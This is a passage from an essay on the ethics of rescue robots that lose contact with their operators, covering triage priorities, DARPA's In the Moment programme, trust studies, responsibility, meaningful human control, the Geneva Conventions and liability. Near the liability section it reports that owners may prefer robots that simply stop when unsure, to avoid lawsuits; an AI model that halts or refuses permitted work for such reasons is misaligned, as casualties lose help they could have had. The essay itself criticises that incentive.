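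Once A is on the trolley, stopping to unload A may also leave them worse off than before the robot came, for example in a corridor full of smoke. The robot would then be harming A as well as failing to help. The debate about numbers leaves such cases out, since Otsuka assumes that the harm would happen if the rescuer did nothing. Many people think it is worse to harm someone than to let them come to harm, so D and E's greater number doesn't settle the matter as easily here as it might have at the entrance.

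The reasons for staying with A therefore grow as the rescue goes on. While the robot is still on its way and A doesn't know it is coming, it can change direction for a clear gain without betraying anyone's trust. Once it has reached A and spoken to them, leaving should require a larger gain. After loading A, the robot would usually do best to finish the trip, then return for the others if there is still time.

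## Can people hand over this choice in advance, and who answers for it?

A cut-off robot follows priorities that somebody chose before it went in, such as saving the most people or giving extra weight to the worst hurt. When a human medic chooses whom to treat first, the family of a casualty who died can ask the medic why. A robot's choice may depend on an engineer, a commander and a medic whose habits the software copies, and none of them knew which casualties the robot would have to choose between.

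An American research programme has tested whether people will hand triage decisions to software that shares their priorities. In simulations they usually prefer it to other software, but this preference doesn't show that they should hand over these decisions.

### Copying a medic's priorities

DARPA announced its In the Moment programme in March 2022. It deals with decisions on which trusted experts disagree, so engineers have no agreed right answers to test the software against. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) contrasts this with self-driving cars, whose makers can check them against the rules of the road. The programme borrowed its solution from medical imaging, where radiologists may disagree about exactly where an organ ends. Researchers there compare the outline drawn by software with the range of outlines that experts draw, and In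 the Moment compares the software's choices with the range of choices that medics make.

DARPA (2023) divided the work between several contractors. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology measure how people decide, Kitware and Parallax build the software, and CACI runs the evaluation. The method works roughly like this:

1. A medic answers a series of short triage cases with no agreed answer. Each case tests an attribute, which is a lasting tendency in how someone decides.
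2. The researchers turn the answers into a profile of the medic.
3. Engineers set the software to a profile. In the version that Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes, a language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a formula picks the option closest to the profile.
4. The researchers score how closely the software's decisions match the medic's.
5. The medic sees decisions by several unnamed decision-makers, rates how far to trust each one, and indicates which of them should make such decisions in future.

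The attributes have changed over the years. Researchers chose those for the dataset in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) from earlier studies and interviews with triage experts. *ALIGN* (2025) lists that dataset's six attributes as protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism.

One attribute from later tests could determine who is fetched first in the three-casualty example. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) call it "volume of life" in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*. A medic who scores high on it tends to treat several moderately injured people before one critical patient if that saves more lives, and so would fetch B and C first, while a medic who scores low would start with A.

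Cohn and colleagues represent each attribute as a probability distribution, because nobody decides the same way every time. They compare the medic's distribution *P* with the software's distribution *Q* using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

*JSD*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P* / *M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q* / *M*), where *M* = ½ (*P* + *Q*)

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. As a simplified example, suppose a medic favours the greater number of lives in 80% of cases. Software that does so in 50% of cases gets a divergence of 0.07, and software that does so in 20% gets 0.28.

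A low divergence doesn't guarantee agreement on particular cases. If a medic favours the greater number in half of the cases and the software does so in the other half, the divergence is 0, even though they disagree on every case. Cohn and colleagues later developed a scoring method that should reduce this risk, because it compares the answers to each case with those of a larger group of people.

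### Do people delegate more readily?

*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. The published tests measured this with ratings, choices or both. They include the studies by Cohn and colleagues, a pilot in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), and a test with military medical staff in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues).

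| Test | Participants | Did a closer match go with more trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Cohn and colleagues, dry run | 32 military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics | No significant link |
| Cohn and colleagues, next study | Number not given | Yes for volume of life, but not reliably for quality of life |
| Smith and colleagues | 263 civilians without medical training | Yes |
| McVay and colleagues | 64 military medical staff | Yes, but the correlation was weak |

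Cohn and colleagues attribute the dry run's result partly to having only about 12 cases per attribute, when an accurate profile might need 30 to 50. They then added a standard score of how badly each casualty was hurt, which made the trade-offs in the cases clearer and gave the result in the second row. Afterwards they recalculated the scores with their new method and found a link for both attributes. The new method may well be better, but they changed the scoring after a disappointing result, so it needs to be confirmed with new participants.

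In the civilian pilot, the software either made the same choice as the participant in a similar case or made the opposite one. When it made the same choice, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. Participants who got no explanation of the software's choice tended to trust it less, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Smith and colleagues suggest that explanations help most when people already agree with the software, but they found no significant evidence of this in their statistical model.

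McVay and colleagues showed each participant decisions made by three versions of the software: one set to a profile close to the participant's own, one set to a distant profile, and an untuned baseline. The correlation between match and trust was 0.22 when they tested one attribute at a time and 0.23 for several together, so the match explained only about 5% of the variation in trust. But when participants had to choose between the version tuned to them and the baseline, they chose the tuned one 85% of the time.

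These two results are compatible because a forced choice doesn't measure how much someone trusts the version they prefer. A medic would have to pick one even if they would rather keep both away from patients.

The 85% figure is also easy to misread. According to Kitware, the programme's first phase dealt with military triage, and tuned software earned higher trust ratings than the baseline. The second phase began in April 2025, added cybersecurity, and aimed to raise the preference for tuned software over the baseline from 60% to 85%. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) instead describes the target as the share of decisions that people delegate to AI, which would be a much bigger achievement. McVay and colleagues' result fits the description of 85% as a preference over the baseline, though they don't date their test or name its phase.

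British medics took part in similar trials in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, researchers first measured each participant's priorities in desktop cases and then in virtual reality. They had the AI act as a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or clashed with them, and asked whether the participant would delegate to it. ParaData, a history site for Britain's airborne forces, lists 16 Medical Regiment among the participants. The official announcement in March 2026 did not include the number of participants or any results.

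Participants in the British trials learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI, and Cohn and colleagues did not tell their participants either. This keeps general feelings about machines from affecting the ratings. But the tests therefore measure whether people will delegate to someone who decides as they do, and some might change their minds on learning that the decision-maker is a robot.

### Is the preferred decision-maker a good one?

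People naturally approve of decisions they would have made themselves, including bad ones. In the triage drill described earlier, emergency staff preferred START to a method they applied more accurately. If they had chosen a robot based on which method they would rather delegate to, they would have chosen the less accurate robot.

In the Moment can't detect this kind of mistake in its main tests, because it deliberately uses cases without an agreed answer. That is reasonable for studying values, but many errors in a collapsed building will be factual. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person who delegates should weigh three things: how closely the agent shares their values, how accurate its beliefs are, and what it is able to do. The three-casualty example shows how these can pull apart for an operator who wants the most survivors:

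| What the operator can rely on | Expected survivors |
|---|---|
| A robot that shares this aim and has the right facts | 1.6 |
| A robot that fetches the worst hurt first and has the right facts | 1.1 |
| A robot that shares the aim but wrongly takes B for dead and leaves B behind | 0.8 |
| A robot that does nothing until the link returns | 0 |

The robot with different priorities and good information is better, by the operator's own standard, than the one with the same priorities and bad information, so choosing the robot with the higher match score would mean choosing the worse one.

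The last row matters because, with the link down, the alternative to the robot's decision is no decision at all, rather than the operator's. Even a robot with imperfect priorities may therefore be worth sending. The same paper finds that trusting an agent with every possible problem requires almost perfectly shared values and complete trust in its beliefs. A robot that works in one building for an hour doesn't need to meet that standard.

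### Whose priorities should the robot follow?

Medics in the tests said which decision-maker they would trust. The casualties were simulated, so the tests did not include their views, but real casualties would have more at stake than the medic. If a robot copies the medic on duty, A's chance of survival may depend on who that medic is. It is zero if the medic wants to save the most people, and 0.3 if the medic gives A's survival more than about 2.7 times the weight of anyone else's (the threshold in the previous section).

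The same is true when human medics do the work, because they also disagree. But an emergency service can easily give all its robots the same priorities, which it can't do with its medics, so if it tunes each robot to a different person, it has chosen to keep the variation. Matching a robot to its medic might make the medic more comfortable about letting it go, which has some value if the medic would otherwise keep it outside, but it gives A no reason to accept the result.

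Cohn and colleagues recognise some of these dangers. They warn that software tuned to one person can amplify that person's biases, for example by putting severely disabled patients last if that person cares strongly about quality of life after treatment. They think personal profiles should complement official standards and never override them.

*An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*, a paper on the British triage drone project ATRACT described earlier, considers casualties, commanders and affected civilians as well as the medics who operate the drone. But considering casualties is different from asking them. An unconscious person can't answer, and a conscious one who has just learned that the robot can't save everybody can hardly give a calm opinion.

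Armies and mining companies could ask their soldiers and workers to agree on a policy before anyone is hurt, as in Taurek's example of the islanders. Their agreement would justify the robot's priorities better than a match with one medic's priorities does, provided that the people who know they will always be hardest to reach get something in return.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine only if they can know how it will behave and have some control over it. The makers and operators of ordinary machines usually meet this condition. But a machine that keeps learning in use may behave in ways its makers could not predict and its operators could not prevent. It then seems unfair to blame the makers or operators, but also unfair to leave the victims with nobody to blame.

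Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, used a similar idea against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He asks who could be responsible if such a weapon committed a war crime:

1. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could make mistakes, and the more autonomous it is, the less they determine what it does.
2. The commander who sent the weapon did not choose its target and could not have predicted the choice.
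3. The weapon itself can't be responsible, because nobody can punish a machine that is unable to suffer.

Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. If these three are the only candidates and none of them qualifies, armies should not use such weapons.

The most common reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict exactly what will go wrong. If a fire chief reads that a robot fails to detect breathing in one in five living casualties and still sends it in, the chief has accepted that it may leave someone behind. A designer who hid that figure from the chief would carry more of the blame.

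In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robot does. This would ensure that somebody answers for its actions. But it would be a formality if that person had no way to judge the robot, or would lose their job for refusing to sign.

How serious the gap is depends on how the robot decides. Suppose a scheduling program fetches B and C first and A dies. The program did what its designers intended, and they can explain why they chose to maximize the expected number of survivors. Responsibility is spread more thinly if the robot uses software tuned to a medic's profile. Psychologists wrote the test cases, engineers built the language model's instructions, the medic answered the questions and a commander approved the mission. All of them influenced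 the result, but perhaps none of them decided that someone like A should go last, so each can plausibly blame another.

Sparrow's argument, like the earlier one about acting for the right reasons, is weaker for rescue than for war, because A was already dying when the robot arrived. Sometimes nobody is to blame when a rescuer, human or machine, fails to save someone.

Families may still want something other than blame. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* notes that many people want to know that whoever was responsible for a relative's death feels regret or did their best. A robot can't offer them that, even if machines can act for reasons. Someone from the rescue service would have to meet the family and know enough about the decision to answer their questions.

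### Meaningful control without a link

Many governments and campaigners want autonomous weapons to remain under "meaningful human control". If that means that a person approves every choice, a cut-off robot can never be under such control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a less demanding account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with two conditions:

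- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that they are morally responsible for its effects.

A robot does not need a link to its operators to meet both conditions, and even a perfect link does not guarantee that it will. The Bristol robot that turned back and forth between two people failed the tracking condition because no one had any reason to want it to switch. A robot fails the tracing condition if everyone responsible for it believes it can reliably recognise severe bleeding when it does little better than chance.

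The most important control over a robot that is likely to lose contact is therefore the **advance instructions** it gets before the mission. Whoever approves them should see what they imply in specific cases. A commander may readily agree to "save as many people as possible" but hesitate on learning that the robot would leave A until last. *Position* (2026), which surveys AI for life-or-death decisions, distinguishes systems whose reasoning a person can understand from those whose reasoning a person can also modify. A commander who can understand the robot's priorities but not change them must either use the robot as it is or not use it at all.

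**Limits on time and area** are another form of control. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommends them for autonomous weapons, and the US rule that stops a cut-off semi-autonomous weapon from choosing new targets serves a similar purpose. Tighter limits on weapons usually mean less harm, but a limit on a rescue robot can mean fewer people survive. If the robot has to be back outside by minute 15, it can bring out only B or C, and the expected number of survivors falls from 1.6 to 0.8. A 30-minute limit makes no difference if the robot fetches B and C first, but if it fetches A first, it has to leave one of the others behind, and the expected number falls from 1.1 to 0.7.

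A limit on where the robot may go works the same way. If engineers have declared the west wing too unstable, a robot that stays out of it may protect casualties and human rescuers from a further collapse, but it abandons anyone lying there. Whoever draws that boundary should know that they are making part of the choice.

Records let people review a choice that they could not supervise. A useful record would include the robot's estimates at the time, the orders of rescue it compared, the instructions it was following and anything that made it change its plan. It should also list the casualties the robot detected but did not reach, so that investigators can see the harm done by waiting. They should judge the choice by what the robot could have known, and then ask separately whether it should have known more. Records come too late to help A, but they may show that a rule needs changing before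 the next mission, and they let whoever meets the family give a definite account of what happened.

### Only urgent medical reasons

International law restricts the priorities an army may give such a robot. Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention (1949), which protects wounded and sick members of the armed forces, "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". The article also forbids adverse distinctions based on sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinions or similar criteria. The First Additional Protocol (1977) extends the principle to wounded civilians for states that have joined it.

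A robot that carries people out isn't treating them in the narrow sense. But Article 12 also requires that the wounded receive care without discrimination, and Article 15 requires the parties to search for the wounded and collect them without delay. It would be strange if an army could leave enemy soldiers in the rubble because its robot wasn't equipped to give medical treatment.

Article 12 doesn't settle the order in the three-casualty example, because there are medical reasons for either order. A's need is the most urgent, but B and C would lose more by waiting. Triage already allows for people who are unlikely to survive, so an army could probably defend either order, though it could not defend putting A first for being a colonel.

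Several attributes in the military tests are much harder to reconcile with the rule. McVay and colleagues measured "affiliation focus", the tendency to favour patients from one's own unit, and "merit focus", the tendency to consider whether patients are to blame for the situation. The British trials included similar attributes, with questions such as whether a medic would treat an injured attacker or the victim first. Neither loyalty nor guilt is an urgent medical reason. Even if two soldiers have the same injuries, the rule does not allow loyalty to decide who is treated first, though a lottery could.

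Researchers can legitimately measure these tendencies, since real medics have them and it is useful to know how they affect decisions. But a medic who favours a friend breaks the rule once, under great stress, while an army that programs its robots to do the same has made that preference its policy. The software should therefore exclude unlawful reasons first and use a personal profile only to choose among the remaining options.

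Quality of life is a less clear case. A doctor can describe a patient's likely recovery in medical terms, but quality of life isn't obviously a matter of urgency, and judging by it, like counting years of life, tends to disadvantage people who are already disabled. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2021 that lawmakers had to protect disabled people from such disadvantage when intensive care runs short. The ruling concerned hospitals in peacetime, but a public rescue service would be wise to expect the same objection.

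### Does a duty to rescue reach the robot's owner?

Civilian law has much less guidance on whom to rescue first. In England and most US states, passers-by generally have no legal duty to help a stranger unless, for example, they caused the danger. Germany and France make it a crime not to help someone in danger when one reasonably could. The maximum prison sentence is normally one year in Germany and five in France.

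These duties fall on people, so a robot can't break them. They might apply to its owner, if the owner stands outside a burning building with a working robot and refuses to send it in. It is uncertain whether a court would count sending a robot as help the owner owes. Once the robot is inside and out of contact, its owner can't change what it does, and the law can't reasonably require the owner to. The owner may still have to do whatever else is possible, such as telling the fire service where the robot was heading.

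German criminal lawyers generally accept that someone who has two equally strong duties to rescue, but can fulfil only one, acts lawfully whichever they choose. This principle would cover a robot owner whose machine fetched B before C, but it gives designers little guidance on whether A's claim is as strong as those of B and C together.

A fire service is more likely to be liable if its robot makes someone's situation worse than if it fails to rescue them. In *Capital & Counties v Hampshire County Council* (1997), the English Court of Appeal held that a fire brigade doesn't owe a duty of care merely because it attends a fire, but that it can be liable if its negligence makes matters worse. In one of the cases covered by the judgment, a fire officer had ordered the building's sprinklers turned off. By the same reasoning, a fire service would probably not have to compensate A's family if its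 robot went to B first, but it might if the robot picked A up and then put A down in a corridor full of smoke.

If owners risk a lawsuit when the robot acts and almost nothing when it stops, they may prefer a robot that stops, however much that harms the casualties. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by protecting owners who follow approved instructions and keep proper records, while leaving them liable for carelessness.

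The manufacturer may be liable too. New European Union rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects, even without proof of negligence. A casualty would have to show that the robot was less safe than people were entitled to expect and that the defect caused the injury, which is difficult when the building's collapse could have caused it instead. A claim might succeed if the robot dropped someone, but a claim that it rescued people in a poor order would depend on what would have happened in a different order, and the casualty would need the robot's records to show that.

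### How people judge a robot's choice

*Ethical concerns in rescue robotics* (Battistuzzi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2021) reviews the academic literature and groups its concerns into seven themes: fairness and discrimination, false or excessive expectations, the replacement of human workers, privacy, responsibility, safety, and trust. Several of these affect how people will judge a cut-off robot. For example, survivors who expect too much from it may mistake a reasonable failure for negligence, and those who distrust it may refuse to get on.

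People don't hold robots to quite the same standards as humans. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Bertram Malle and colleagues asked 316 people online about a runaway train that would kill four miners unless a repairman, or in other versions a repair robot, diverted it onto a track where it would kill one. Participants expected the robot to divert the train more than they expected the man to, and they blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. They blamed the man more for diverting the train than for doing nothing.

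A follow-up by Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), found the same difference between robots and people, but only when the picture showed a mechanical-looking robot. People judged a humanlike robot much as they judged a person. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) compared the United States and Japan and found similar patterns of blame in both.

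On this evidence, people might blame a tracked rescue robot for standing still more than they would blame a frightened human rescuer. That would be awkward for makers who choose stopping as the default because it seems less likely to get them into trouble. But the evidence may not carry over to rescue, because diverting the train kills somebody who was safe, while the robot in the three-casualty example only decides whom to help.

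*Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) came closer to that choice, with eight experiments about rescue after an accident. The rescuer could save either one innocent victim or two people who had caused the accident. Participants judged a robot more favourably if it saved the one innocent person. When all the victims were equally innocent or equally guilty, they preferred it to save two. Many participants therefore wanted a robot to consider blame as well as the number of people saved. This is something like merit focus, which the Geneva rule would forbid in war.

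Studies also disagree about whether people want a machine to decide. Smith and colleagues cite Bigman and Gray (2018), whose participants preferred humans to make life-and-death decisions in medicine, driving, law and the military, partly because machines lack feelings. They contrast this with Candrian and Scherer (2022), who found that people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to another person because an AI seemed less likely to act in its own interest. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, people who wrote about good triage decision-makers described automated ones as free from bias more often than human ones.

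All these participants read about imaginary emergencies, with time to think and nobody they knew in danger. Their answers can help a rescue service predict complaints and decide what to explain to the public before it uses a robot. The answers are weaker evidence about what the robot should do, because the same people judged the same choice differently depending on whether the robot was humanlike or mechanical, and a robot's appearance doesn't affect a casualty's chances.
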